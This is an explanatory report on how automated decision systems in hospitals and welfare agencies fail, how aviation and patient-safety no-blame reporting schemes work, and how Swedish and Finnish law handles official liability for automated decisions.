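# No-blame incident reporting and safety cases for automated decision systems in public services

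## What automated recommendations do in public services and how they fail

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or recommends one to an official or clinician. Hospitals use these systems to identify patients who may be getting worse, welfare agencies use them to choose which claims to check, and city departments use them to decide whose case comes first. The organization that uses a system is its deployer, and the company or team that makes it is its provider. Sometimes the same organization is both. Two practices from other hazardous fields are relevant to how a deployer finds and controls a system's errors. Under no-blame reporting, nobody punishes staff for errors they disclose. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. How well either practice suits automated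 decision systems depends on how those systems fail.

### Two invented systems

Suppose a hospital runs an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics and fluids lower the chance of death. Every fifteen minutes, the software calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient, using the age, pulse, temperature and blood results in their electronic record. If the score reaches 30, a warning appears on the nurse's screen. The nurse examines the patient and either dismisses the warning or calls a doctor, who may order antibiotics. The warning gets a patient with sepsis treated some hours sooner, but it may also lead to unnecessary antibiotics for a patient without it. If a patient's infection is spreading but their score stays at 22, no warning appears, and treatment depends on someone noticing the problem without the software's help.

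Many hospitals use a similar system, the Epic Sepsis Model from the American medical-records company Epic Systems, which also scores patients from 0 to 100 every fifteen minutes. Epic counted 731 hospitals using the second version in August 2025, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). It is harder to say how much a prompt response helps. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a five-hospital study of a different sepsis alert, in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower, after adjustment, among patients whose alert staff confirmed within three hours. The quick responses were not assigned at random, so part of the gap may come from differences between the patients.

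Suppose a city pays housing benefit to 40,000 households. Once a month, its software uses past investigations to estimate how likely each claim is to contain an overpayment, based on declared income, rent, household size and recent changes of address. The city has enough reviewers for 800 claims, so it sets the threshold to select the 800 with the highest estimates. A reviewer writes to the household asking for payslips and a tenancy agreement, then leaves the benefit alone, corrects it or stops it. A household with a correct claim spends an evening on paperwork at best, and may lose its rent money if the letter goes to an old address.

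Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a real tool similar to the city score. New claimants of Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment arrives. The software uses data from the claim to estimate the probability of fraud and refers high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or declines them, according to DWP's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. The legal magazine Counsel describes another DWP tool that gives every recipient of housing benefit a risk score. DWP is also testing a model that picks existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The article quotes researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab as finding that only 21 per cent of reviews turn up a payment error.

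A person makes the final decision in all of these cases, but the recommendation has effects before then. Among DWP's advances, the median one that staff approved after a referral arrived a day later than the median one approved automatically. When the software does not refer a case, the human safeguard does not apply.

### How each step goes wrong

A recommendation can go wrong before the system calculates anything, because the data it receives are wrong or missing. In the hospital, a nurse may type a temperature into the wrong patient's record, or the blood count may not have come back yet. In the city, an employer may report a yearly bonus as monthly pay. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, points out that a bank manager who sees an absurd income will ask the applicant about it, whereas software checks only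 if someone has programmed it to. Missing data can do as much damage as wrong data. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour of care when there is no blood count, but at the four American health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, between 10 and 30 per cent of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it in that first hour, so the alert could not have helped them, however good the model was.

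Coding errors break the link between the data and the program. If a laboratory changes the internal code for its blood count and the alert software still searches for the old one, the software treats every result as missing. The ward gets fewer warnings, and no error message appears. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) traced real failures to changed codes, software upgrades and accidental edits of rules, and found that missing alerts are particularly hard to detect. Coding errors can also cause false alerts. In *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) collected nine cases involving the recorded route by which a drug enters the body, some with false alerts and some with missed ones.

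A score may measure the wrong thing even when its inputs are clean. The city's software was trained on overpayments that past investigators found, so its scores partly reflect where those investigators looked. Caetano and colleagues describe a health-care algorithm that used past spending as a proxy for medical need. Black patients had poorer access to care, so less was spent on them at the same level of illness, and the algorithm recommended them for extra help less often. Sepsis is also difficult to predict consistently because it has competing definitions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that one model's accuracy and hours of advance warning varied substantially with the definition used.

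Somebody then has to choose a threshold, and a lower one catches more cases but raises more false alarms. Suppose 400 of the invented hospital's 10,000 patients develop sepsis. With the threshold at 30, suppose the alert catches 60 per cent of them, or 240 people, and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 9,600, or 960 people, so one warning in five is right. With the threshold at 20, suppose it catches 80 per cent but wrongly flags 25 per cent of the rest, giving 320 true warnings and 2,400 false ones, so fewer than one in eight is right. The lower threshold catches 80 more patients but adds 1,440 false alarms. Whether it is the better choice depends on how many nurses are on shift, which the software provider does not know.

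Borrowing a threshold from another hospital is risky. Wong and colleagues found that the score at which the Epic model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. Each health system had first tuned the model on its own past patients. At those thresholds, between 13 and 26 per cent of flagged hospital visits involved sepsis.

Staff can also introduce errors when they act on a recommendation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. A city reviewer who knows that a claim scored 94 may treat a bank transfer from the claimant's sister as hidden income and stop the benefit. *Just accountability structures* (Hirvonen, 2023), a legal study of automated decisions in the public sector, cites research in which civil servants hesitated or were unable to question a suggested outcome, so systems meant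 to advise could end up determining the decision. DWP tries to prevent this by not showing employees the risk rating or telling them that the model made the referral, and by mixing control cases in with the high-risk ones.

Staff can also err the other way, by dismissing everything. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 kinds of pop-up alert at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides, and staff overrode those eleven about 95 per cent of the time. One, meant to identify patients with suicidal thoughts, was triggered by a diagnosis such as depression on the patient's general problem list, whatever the reason for admission. Nurses overrode it 98 per cent of the time. Dismissing such an alert is probably reasonable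 in most cases, but the habit carries over to cases where the alert is right.

Muting repeat alerts is a common remedy for this, but it can make a model less accurate. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a preprint, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) simulated an eight-hour mute on the Epic model at three Boston-area hospitals. The model's ability to tell patients apart fell from 0.62 to 0.53, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts while sepsis was setting in. The simulation used the model without local tuning, so a tuned version might do better.

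Misuse, unlike misjudging an output, means putting a working system to a purpose nobody tested. The hospital extends its alert to the maternity ward, where a normal pulse is higher. The city passes its review scores to the housing office, which treats them as a list of suspected cheats. Caetano and colleagues call the spread to new settings "domain creep" and also warn about buyers who assume that a vendor has already done the checking.

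Drift sets in after launch, when the system stays the same as circumstances change. If rents rise, for instance, honest claims start to resemble the overpayments of five years ago. A system can also alter the data that people use to judge it. Wong and colleagues note that a sepsis alert may prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which their definition of sepsis counts as evidence of infection. The alert can then seem more accurate simply because staff acted on it. Sepsis rates at their hospitals stayed level after staff began using the new model, which is evidence against a large effect there.

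### One case or many

Some of these failures are obvious to the people involved in a case. A nurse can see that the temperature on the screen belongs to another patient, and a claimant can see that the city's letter lists a job she left last year. But no one can detect unequal error rates between groups by looking at a single case.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment for the year to March 2025, compares each age group with claimants aged 35 to 44. The model referred requests from people aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of the younger group, but those referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to end in a refusal. Older people's requests were therefore at least 2.8 times as likely to be referred by mistake, which none of the claimants could have worked out from their own experience of a delayed payment.

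The results for nationality are harder to interpret. The model referred non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate of UK nationals, and about the same share of referrals ended in refusal, so non-UK nationals faced more than twice as many mistaken referrals per request. Whether the extra scrutiny was justified depends on how much fraud each group's requests contained, including requests that were never referred. DWP counts a referral as correct whenever an employee refuses the advance, even if the refusal was wrong. The department judged that there were "minimal concerns" of unfair treatment, kept the model running and committed to retraining it.

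The sepsis model's accuracy also varies with age, and which group fares worse depends on whether one counts missed cases or false alarms. Tuttle and colleagues found that, with the alert threshold at 25, the model detected 35 per cent of sepsis cases in patients under 34 and 67 per cent in those over 69. It also wrongly flagged nearly a third of hospital stays without sepsis in the older group, against under 1 per cent in the younger. The detection rate for the younger group is based on only 54 cases.

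Missed warnings also tend to become visible only across many cases. A nurse may report a warning that makes no sense, but nothing prompts anyone to report a warning that never came. Someone has to count warnings over weeks or look through low-scoring cases, as DWP does when it sends staff a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk. The delay does more harm when a system handles many cases. A clerk who misunderstands tax law can mishandle only a limited number of files in a day, while Hirvonen cites Finnish cases in which errors in automated taxation affected thousands of taxpayers.

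### Fixed rules as well as machine learning

Both invented systems use machine learning, which means that software worked out from past cases how much weight to give each piece of data. A rule-based system follows instructions that a person wrote, such as "flag any claim whose declared income differs from tax records by more than £500". Such systems belong in this report too, because a rule can be wrong even if anyone with access can read it. The £500 rule will flag seasonal workers if it compares one month's pay with a twelfth of the year's. That comparison assumes people earn the same amount every month, and a similar assumption lay behind Australia's robodebt scandal.

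Fixed rules drift as well, because the conditions they were written for change. One of the Mayo Clinic alerts warned staff when a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. In April 2023, staff began overriding it much more often. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it. Around that time, however, the hospital group had ended universal masking for COVID-19 and begun to require masks only around high-risk patients, so the rule no longer fitted the hospitals' policy.

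Hirvonen uses the term automated decision-making for both kinds of software and doubts that accountability rules should differ according to the technology, but accepts that cause and effect may be easier to trace in a rule-based system. That seems right. A readable rule makes a problem easier to diagnose, but only after someone has noticed it.

### Incidents, hazards and what connects them

Safety specialists distinguish events from the conditions that produce them. An incident is an event in which a system's output or use caused harm or a wrong decision, as when the city stops a household's rent money because the software counted one salary twice. A near miss is an error caught before it causes harm, as when the reviewer spots the double-counted salary before the payments stop. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, whether or not it has done so. The mismatch between the laboratory's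 new code and the alert's old one is a hazard from the day of the change, even if no patient on the ward has sepsis that week.

Most people want some limit on no-blame reporting, which taken literally would protect anyone who admitted to anything. A just culture rule protects honest error but not wilful misconduct or gross negligence. Hirvonen points out that legislators have written such a rule into European aviation law. In the invented hospital, it would protect a nurse who dismissed forty false warnings and then a true one, but not a nurse who disabled the alert to get a quiet shift, knowing that patients depended on it.

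Reports also need an escalation route and a hazard log. An escalation route is the defined path for taking a doubt about one output to someone with authority to correct or stop the system. A hazard log is the running record of each hazard, its causes, its controls and the remaining risk.

Suppose a nurse reports an obviously septic patient who triggered no warning. She missed the signs herself for an hour, so she reports the case only because she trusts that nobody will punish her for it. The report goes through the escalation route to a manager who can order hourly manual checks while the alert is unreliable. An analyst finds the changed laboratory code and records the hazard in the log, with its cause and the patients it could affect. In response, the hospital adds two controls. The laboratory must announce code changes in advance, and someone compares the number of warnings each day with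 the usual number. The hospital had claimed in its safety case that the alert receives every blood count. That claim was false, so the hospital must rewrite that part of the argument around the new controls and produce evidence that they work, or stop using the alert.

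## How aviation and patient-safety reporting systems work

Aviation regulators have written rules for fifty years to earn the kind of trust that led the nurse in the hypothetical hospital to report her own delay. Health authorities have also built reporting systems, with different protections, and federal investigators have measured how much harm goes unrecorded in the hospital systems.

The American aviation reporting system began after a crash that a wider warning might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control as they approached Dulles Airport in Virginia. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. Their airline told its own pilots, but no system existed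 for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. It decided that people would report more freely to a neutral body, so it asked NASA, the space and aeronautics agency, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules.

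### One report through the American system

Suppose an airline captain mishears a clearance and levels off at 4,000 feet instead of 5,000. No other aircraft is near, but she has broken a federal flying rule. That evening she describes the mistake in a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Anyone may file a report, but airline and air-taxi pilots sent 53 per cent of the 8,846 that NASA received in February 2026. Controllers and mechanics each sent about 3 per cent.

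Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The staff are mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They look for reports of crimes and accidents, which get no confidentiality. NASA leaves the reporter's name on these and sends crime reports to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accident reports to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. The captain's report describes neither a crime nor an accident, so it stays with NASA.

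The analysts put every report into a broad category but choose only some for detailed analysis and the public database. If they choose the captain's, they combine it with any report her first officer filed about the same descent. They then code the event in a standard vocabulary so that researchers can find similar cases. An analyst may also phone the captain to ask, for instance, whether another flight on the frequency had a similar call sign.

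The form has a strip at the top for the reporter's name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. Analysts delete anything else that could identify the reporter or their colleagues, and NASA destroys the original report. NASA then cannot tell the FAA who filed it, and the FAA has promised not to ask. The FAA wrote in its 2021 circular that nobody had breached the system's confidentiality while NASA ran it.

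When a report describes a hazard that other crews could meet, NASA sends an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it. After one alert in 2023, the FAA found that a published route chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for a holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. After another alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that was hard to see in bad weather, even though the area met the official standards. NASA had issued more than 8,150 alerts by April 2026. It has no authority to order a correction, so it depends on the recipient's cooperation.

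NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023, the last full year in its briefing. That is about 8,800 a month, compared with about 400 a month in the program's early days. The number has grown since 2023. The trade publication AIN (2025) put the 2025 average at 11,000 a month, and NASA wrote in April 2026 that it generally receives more than 10,000 a month.

### The waiver of penalties

The FAA may not use a report in any enforcement action unless it describes a crime or an accident. The FAA could still learn of the captain's descent some other way, perhaps from the controller, and formally find that she broke the rule. If she then produces the stamped strip and meets the conditions in the circular, the FAA will neither fine her nor suspend her certificate.

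The captain must have sent her report within ten days of the violation, or of when she learned or should have learned of it. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not involve a crime, an accident or conduct that shows she is unqualified or incompetent to fly. The FAA must not have found her in violation of its rules during the previous five years. Air traffic controllers fall under a separate programme.

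Confidentiality and the waiver are therefore separate benefits. A pilot with a violation on her record from three years ago cannot get the waiver, but the FAA still cannot use her report against her. A pilot who gets the waiver may still receive a formal finding of violation.

The waiver also affects what people report. The FAA acknowledges that some reporters write mainly to reduce their own culpability, although it considers this increasingly the exception. Honest reporters can also be wrong. Even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's data. According to *ASRS Database Online*, NASA does not verify the reports. They are good for discovering problems, such as a confusing chart, but much weaker for measuring how often those problems occur.

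### Compulsory reporting in Europe

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which has applied since November 2015, legally requires European aviation staff to report serious events. If the captain flies for a European airline and her mistake brings her aircraft close to another, she must report it within 72 hours, normally to her employer. The employer then has 72 hours to tell the national authority or the EU's aviation safety agency.

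The duty to report covers events that may pose a significant risk and fall into listed categories, such as near collisions, fuel problems and structural defects. It applies to pilots, controllers, aircraft designers, maintenance staff and ground handlers. Every organization must also run a voluntary channel for anything else a reporter considers a hazard, and people outside the listed jobs can use it.

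If the employer's analysis of a report finds an actual or potential safety risk, it must send the authority preliminary results within 30 days of the report and, in principle, final results within three months. It must also carry out any corrective action it finds necessary, check whether the action works and tell its staff what happened. The legislators reasoned that people report more when they see results.

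An airline that receives the report directly knows who wrote it, so the captain cannot rely on anonymity as she could with NASA. European law protects her by limiting what others may do with the information. Within the airline, only the staff who handle reports may see her personal details, unless an investigation makes wider access absolutely necessary. No national database may contain her name.

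The authorities may not start proceedings over an inadvertent infringement that they learned of only through a report. In a disciplinary or administrative case, nobody may use a report against the person who filed it or anyone it mentions. Employers may not penalize employees based on what they reported.

These protections do not cover wilful misconduct. They also do not cover a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure to take the care the situation plainly required, if the conduct caused foreseeable damage or seriously compromised aviation safety. Ordinary carelessness falls well short of this second exception. The captain who misheard a number keeps her protection, and a captain who skips a checklist item at the end of a long day most likely does too. A captain who switches off a terrain alarm and keeps descending through cloud to save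 time would probably lose it.

The protection has gaps even below the threshold. National criminal law still applies, and an injured passenger can still bring a civil claim, although member states may extend the protection to both kinds of case. Each organization also writes its own just culture rules after consulting staff representatives, so an employer may be the first to judge whether an employee's conduct crossed the threshold. An employee who thinks the employer has broken the rules can complain to a national body. Britain kept the same threshold in its version of the law, *Article 16 Protection of the information source*, under which the Civil Aviation Authority receives these complaints.

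The American system misses reports from people who see no reason to file, and NASA cannot make anyone act on the reports it receives. The European system has deadlines and required follow-up, but reporters have to trust an employer who knows their names.

### Reports from hospitals

American veterans' hospitals tried to copy the ASRS, but Pennsylvania's statewide system, the largest patient-safety database of its kind in the country, is based on a legal duty to report. For example, a nurse who notices from the label that she is about to give a patient someone else's insulin reports the near miss within the hospital. The hospital's patient safety officer must then submit the report to the Patient Safety Authority, a state agency that studies reports but does not regulate hospitals.

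Pennsylvania law calls the nurse's mistake an "incident", which covers near misses and events that reached a patient without causing an unanticipated injury or requiring extra care. If the patient had received the insulin, collapsed and needed treatment, it would have been a "serious event". Reports of serious events also go to the state Department of Health, which regulates hospitals. Staff can therefore report a near miss without sending it to the regulator, but the regulator still learns about serious injuries. According to the Patient Safety Authority (2026), Pennsylvania is the only state that requires reports of all safety events, however minor.

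*Patient Safety Trends in 2024* (Kepner and Jones, 2025) counted 315,418 reports for 2024, 9.5 per cent more than the year before. *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025* (Kepner and Jones, 2026) counted 326,672 for 2025, a further increase of 3.6 per cent. In both years, 96 per cent of reports described incidents in the legal sense and 4 per cent described serious events.

England has a national equivalent, the Learn from Patient Safety Events service, which replaced an older national reporting system. Health service staff can use it to record events, whether or not a patient was harmed, and risks that have not yet led to an event.

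American hospitals can also send reports to a Patient Safety Organization, which the federal government lists as qualified to collect and analyse them. These reports, which can include the hospital's analysis of what went wrong, are legally privileged under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, so a patient who sues the hospital generally cannot obtain them or use them as evidence. The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record, so the record of what staff did remains available to a court.

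This protects the hospital's report from outsiders, while the European aviation rules also protect employees from their employers. Pennsylvania's authority plans to set up its own Patient Safety Organization, partly to encourage more providers to take part.

### How much harm the hospital systems miss

Counting reports cannot show what went unreported, so the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) used medical records instead. Its reviewers read the records of a nationally representative sample of 770 patients who had left hospital in October 2018 and were covered by Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for people over 65. They found 299 events in which care had harmed a patient. They estimated that a quarter of all such patients nationwide suffered harm, and that better care could have prevented 43 per cent of it.

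HHS OIG then asked the hospitals whether they had captured each event in their incident reports or any other surveillance system. Hospitals answered for 266 events and had captured 94 of them, or 35 per cent, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025). The main study, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, reports that hospitals failed to capture about half, or 49 per cent. About one event in six is in neither group, so "half" is a fairly favourable description of the hospitals' results.

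No-blame rules alone may not close the gap. In many cases, staff did not regard the event as harm, or said that capturing it was not standard practice. The hospital's definition of harm was often narrow. A nurse who thinks of an infection as an ordinary complication will not report it, however safe she feels. HHS OIG recommended that two federal health agencies develop a common classification of patient harm. Both agreed, but HHS OIG still lists the recommendation as unimplemented.

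Hospitals investigated few of the events they captured, and fewer still led to safety improvements. Medicare or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to outside authorities, but they reported only 5. State rules covered 8 of those 15, and hospitals reported one of the 8. Two of the seven events they failed to report to states contributed to a patient's death, including a five-day delay in surgery for dying intestinal tissue. Fifteen events are too few to estimate a national rate precisely.

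Some failures to report came from confusion about the rules. One hospital did not report an intestinal infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but the reviewing physicians concluded that it had developed more than three days after admission.

HHS OIG's 2012 study found that hospitals had failed to capture 86 per cent of harm events, so the 2025 figure suggests real improvement, though part of the difference may come from what each study counted. AHRQ PSNet's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) describes the earlier study as concerning incident reports, while the later study also counted harm that hospitals captured through other surveillance. This method is slow, as the results published in 2025 describe care in 2018.

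In the study, hospitals voluntarily reported 7 of the 79 captured events that they had no duty to report. That count excludes anything sent to a Patient Safety Organization, because that information is legally privileged. The privilege is meant to encourage reporting, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to find out how much reporting takes place.

Under-reporting also occurs in nursing homes and aviation. Nursing homes failed to report 43 per cent of falls that caused major injury and a hospital stay among residents enrolled in Medicare, according to a September 2025 study listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*. The FAA says that ASRS reports cover only some events, because some people have never heard of the system and others judge an event too minor to report.

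### Why more reports need not mean more harm

The number of reports depends on how many events happen and what share of them people report. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 harmful events in a year and staff report 14 per cent of them, or 140. The next year it has 900 events, but after a training campaign staff report 35 per cent, or 315. Patients are safer, yet the number of reports has more than doubled. A manager who sets a target for fewer reports could cause staff to report a smaller share of events without preventing any injuries.

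Rebecca Jones, who directs research at Pennsylvania's authority, also says in the Betsy Lehman Center interview *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data* that an increase in reports more often means staff are recognizing and reporting more events. She partly attributes Pennsylvania's growth to her agency's work with hospitals. The agency has an interest in that explanation, but the 2025 figures are compatible with it. Total reports rose by 3.6 per cent, while reports of the most harmful events fell by 5.8 per cent.

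The choice of measure also affects the apparent trend. Pennsylvania's total number of reports rose in 2025, but its preliminary reporting rate fell slightly, to 32 reports per 1,000 patient days. Kepner and Jones warn that year-to-year changes may reflect variation in reporting rather than a broader change in safety.

A falling count is just as ambiguous. ASRS reports dropped from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. There were far fewer flights to report on, so the drop is weak evidence about the safety of each one. In 2025, reports also fell in a programme run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation, an industry body. The foundation suggested seasonal effects, better training and safer flying as possible reasons, but cautioned that participation might have dropped. AIN thought lower participation could be the likelier explanation, since reports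 to the ASRS remained high.

Comparing reports within a set can be more informative than counting them. Jones's team found that falls on the day patients left hospital were more than two and a half times as likely to cause serious injury as falls at other times. The team could find this pattern only because Pennsylvania also collects reports of harmless falls. A general rise in reporting would not produce that difference, but the comparison could still mislead if staff on busy discharge days report serious falls and not harmless ones.

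## Protecting staff who report, and holding public bodies to account

Aviation regulators protect a captain who admits a mistake because they think learning from her report is more valuable than punishing her. It is harder to offer the same protection to an official who has wrongly stopped someone's benefit. The claimant could not take her claim to another agency, and she may want somebody to be held accountable for what happened.

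### The case against punishment

Sidney Dekker, a professor who studies human error and safety, is a leading critic of prosecuting people for mistakes at work. Hirvonen reports his argument that a conviction does little to prevent the next accident because the organization learns nothing from it about what caused the last one. Courts look for a person at fault, and the law typically has no category for an "accident" or a "human error". In a complex system, a failure usually requires several things to go wrong together, none of which would have caused it alone.

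Suppose the invented city stops a household's rent money after its software counts one salary twice. The employer had sent a duplicate payroll file, the software did not check for duplicates, the reviewer had twelve minutes for the case, and the city's letter went to an old address. The household would probably have kept its money if any one of these had been different. If the city dismisses the reviewer, her replacement will have the same files, software and time limit. Dekker calls this single-loop learning, in which the organization deals with the first faulty part it finds, often a person, and looks no further.

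Fear of punishment can also stop people from reporting problems. Hirvonen cites a 2006 study by Jeffcott and colleagues, which suggested that a culture of blame at British train companies made frontline staff reluctant to report problems to their superiors. Almost all operational staff wanted a confidential reporting system. The study is good evidence of what staff feared, but it does not measure how many reports that fear suppressed. The federal study of American hospitals showed that staff also stay silent for other reasons.

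Organizations can be as defensive as their employees. Hirvonen also cites a railway director who said that contracts and an adversarial legal system led companies to argue over which of them was right. A city and its software provider could easily do the same, since whichever admits an error first may have to pay for it.

Dekker and his co-author Hugh Breakey want to keep accountability but concentrate it on repairing harm and changing the conditions that led to it. The reviewer might have to explain how she made the decision and help find other households with the same problem, which would help those households more than dismissing her.

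### The claim of the people harmed

Governments exercise power over people who have not agreed to it, and that power is legitimate partly because governments must answer for it. Hirvonen therefore doubts that a public agency can simply copy arrangements designed to protect air passengers or patients. A scheme could produce excellent safety reports and still fail the people the agency wronged.

The British Post Office scandal shows why they might object. The Post Office treated its faulty Horizon computer system as infallible, and courts convicted sub-postmasters on the basis of its data. According to the Public Law Project, a British legal campaign group, the Post Office had heard about weaknesses in the system but the sub-postmasters had not, and they could not access the system and data behind their convictions. One investigator told the public inquiry that he was not "technically minded"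 enough to question the software. It would be hard to tell the people convicted that nobody involved should face any consequences. But the case also supports Dekker, because the legal system punished people for problems in the software they used.

Sweden's government has recently put more weight on individual responsibility. Its bill to extend officials' criminal liability, *Ett utökat straffrättsligt tjänstemannaansvar* (Regeringen, 2026), argues that the public is entitled to responsible administration and that individuals must be held to account when things go wrong. The bill would create an offence of misusing a public position, for people who intentionally break the law to gain an improper benefit or to disadvantage someone improperly. Parliament's justice committee backed the bill in June 2026, with a proposed start date of 1 August, but four parties objected to the new offence.

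Several organizations that the government consulted feared that officials would become afraid to make decisions. Justitieutskottet's committee report, *Ett utökat straffrättsligt tjänstemannaansvar*, gives the government's reply that this fear should not be exaggerated and that liability might even help officials resist improper pressure. The new offence requires intent, so it does not cover honest mistakes. An older Swedish offence is more of a problem for no-blame reporting because it covers negligence in the exercise of public authority unless the act is minor.

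### Finland's law on automated decisions

Finland has gone further than most countries in attaching personal responsibility to automated decisions. Its constitution makes civil servants responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts. Anyone who suffers a loss through an unlawful act can ask for the official to be punished, and can seek damages from the official or the public body. When software makes a decision, it is unclear which official is responsible.

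Hirvonen analysed the government's bill as it stood on 5 January 2023, before parliament passed it. The bill required authorities to document each phase of a system's development, who took part and what they did, as well as who approved the documents and who was responsible for testing. She saw a risk that people who might face criminal charges would not talk openly about mistakes and near misses.

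The final law took effect on 1 May 2023. It is slightly less detailed than the bill, but Hirvonen notes in an update that the main principles survived. The law, published in Finland's official legal database as *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (Finlex, 2023), requires an authority to record how it divides duties among the people responsible. The authority must name one person responsible for quality assurance and one responsible for monitoring quality and handling errors, though the law does not require them to be different people. If the authority finds an error that could affect a decision, it must act without delay and document the error, its effects and the correction.

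The law also makes employees on ordinary contracts with public bodies criminally liable for the same official offences as civil servants when they work on automated decisions. Such employees are usually liable for fewer of these offences. A court still cannot remove them from office.

These rules help an authority learn from its errors, but they put the person responsible for handling them in an awkward position. Suppose she discovers that she overlooked a fault for three months. The law requires her employer to document the fault, and she is the obvious person to write the record, which could become evidence against her. The law does not protect her for disclosing the fault.

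However, under Finlex's *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen* (2023), the companion law, the rules apply only when no person reviews and approves the decision. The Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH) explains that software that drafts a decision for an officer does not count. The system must also follow rules that a person wrote in advance, and an official must already have dealt with anything that needs individual judgement. The transport agency Traficom says that it does not use machine learning in its automated decisions.

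The invented sepsis alert and housing-benefit score would fall outside the 2023 rules because each uses machine learning to advise a person. A Finnish official who acted on such advice would still be subject to ordinary criminal law.

### Whether a higher threshold solves the problem

Hirvonen thinks that personal liability and just culture can coexist as long as only more serious acts lead to criminal liability, since just culture has limits of its own. Legislators could raise the threshold for punishment if necessary.

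Finland's threshold for criminal liability looks too low for no-blame reporting. According to Finlex's English translation of the Criminal Code, an official who intentionally breaches their duty can be fined or imprisoned for up to a year, and one who does so negligently can be warned or fined. Neither offence applies if the act is minor as a whole, taking into account the harm it caused. European aviation law protects a good deal of carelessness that would count as negligence under the Finnish code. Because the code also considers harm, if two officials were equally careless, only the one whose mistake hurt more people might be guilty.

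It can also be hard to predict which mistakes a court will consider minor. A Finnish judge convicted a defendant of several offences, one of which was too old to prosecute. The Supreme Court later cut the sentence by ten days, seven of which the defendant had already served. It nevertheless acquitted the judge of negligent breach of duty, apparently because it accepted the judge's statement that the old offence had not affected the sentence. The appeal court had not regarded the mistake as minor. An official deciding whether to report an error therefore cannot be very sure of her own legal position.

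Finland's Chancellor of Justice, who supervises the legality of official acts, is less worried. In Oikeuskanslerinvirasto's *Lausuntopyyntö virkarikossäännösten uudistamista koskevista selvityksistä* (2024), a reply to a government consultation, he writes that past cases give a fairly clear framework for judging what is minor. He adds that his office orders only a few prosecutions a year, typically over the work of district courts. That count excludes any cases brought by other prosecutors.

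Hirvonen suggests that personal liability for automation may remain mostly symbolic, because so many people build a system, run it and supply its data that it is hard to prove who caused a particular harm. But the Chancellor supported the new rules partly because they assign specific duties to named people, which makes liability enforceable in practice. He explains that judges often face prosecution because many of the rules they must follow are clear, whereas other officials often exercise discretion. The 2023 law adds clear rules for people who work on automated decisions, so their risk of prosecution may be higher than the small number of past cases suggests.

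A government memorandum suggested that Finland could stop treating negligent breaches as crimes. That would bring the law much closer to just culture, but it would leave even significant carelessness without criminal punishment. The Chancellor opposed the idea, at least until someone had examined whether damages and administrative measures would be enough. A ministry working group is now preparing a broader reform and has until 31 March 2027, according to Oikeusministeriö's *Rikosoikeudellisten virkavastuusäännösten uudistaminen ja korruptiontorjuntadirektiivin kansallinen täytäntöönpano* (2026).

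### How blame reaches the person nearest the output

The reviewer who clicks "approve" is much easier to identify than the people who chose the training data, set the threshold or decided that twelve minutes was enough. Hirvonen cites Ben Green, who argues that blaming individual users shifts responsibility away from managers and vendors. She also cites Ben Wagner, who rejects the assumption that either the human or the machine must be at fault, since both contribute to the decision.

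Human review can protect an agency more than it protects the public. If the agency says an official makes every final decision, it has someone to blame when the software is wrong, even if she had neither the time nor the information to overrule it. A fair investigation would have to establish what she could realistically have noticed before deciding whether she was careless.

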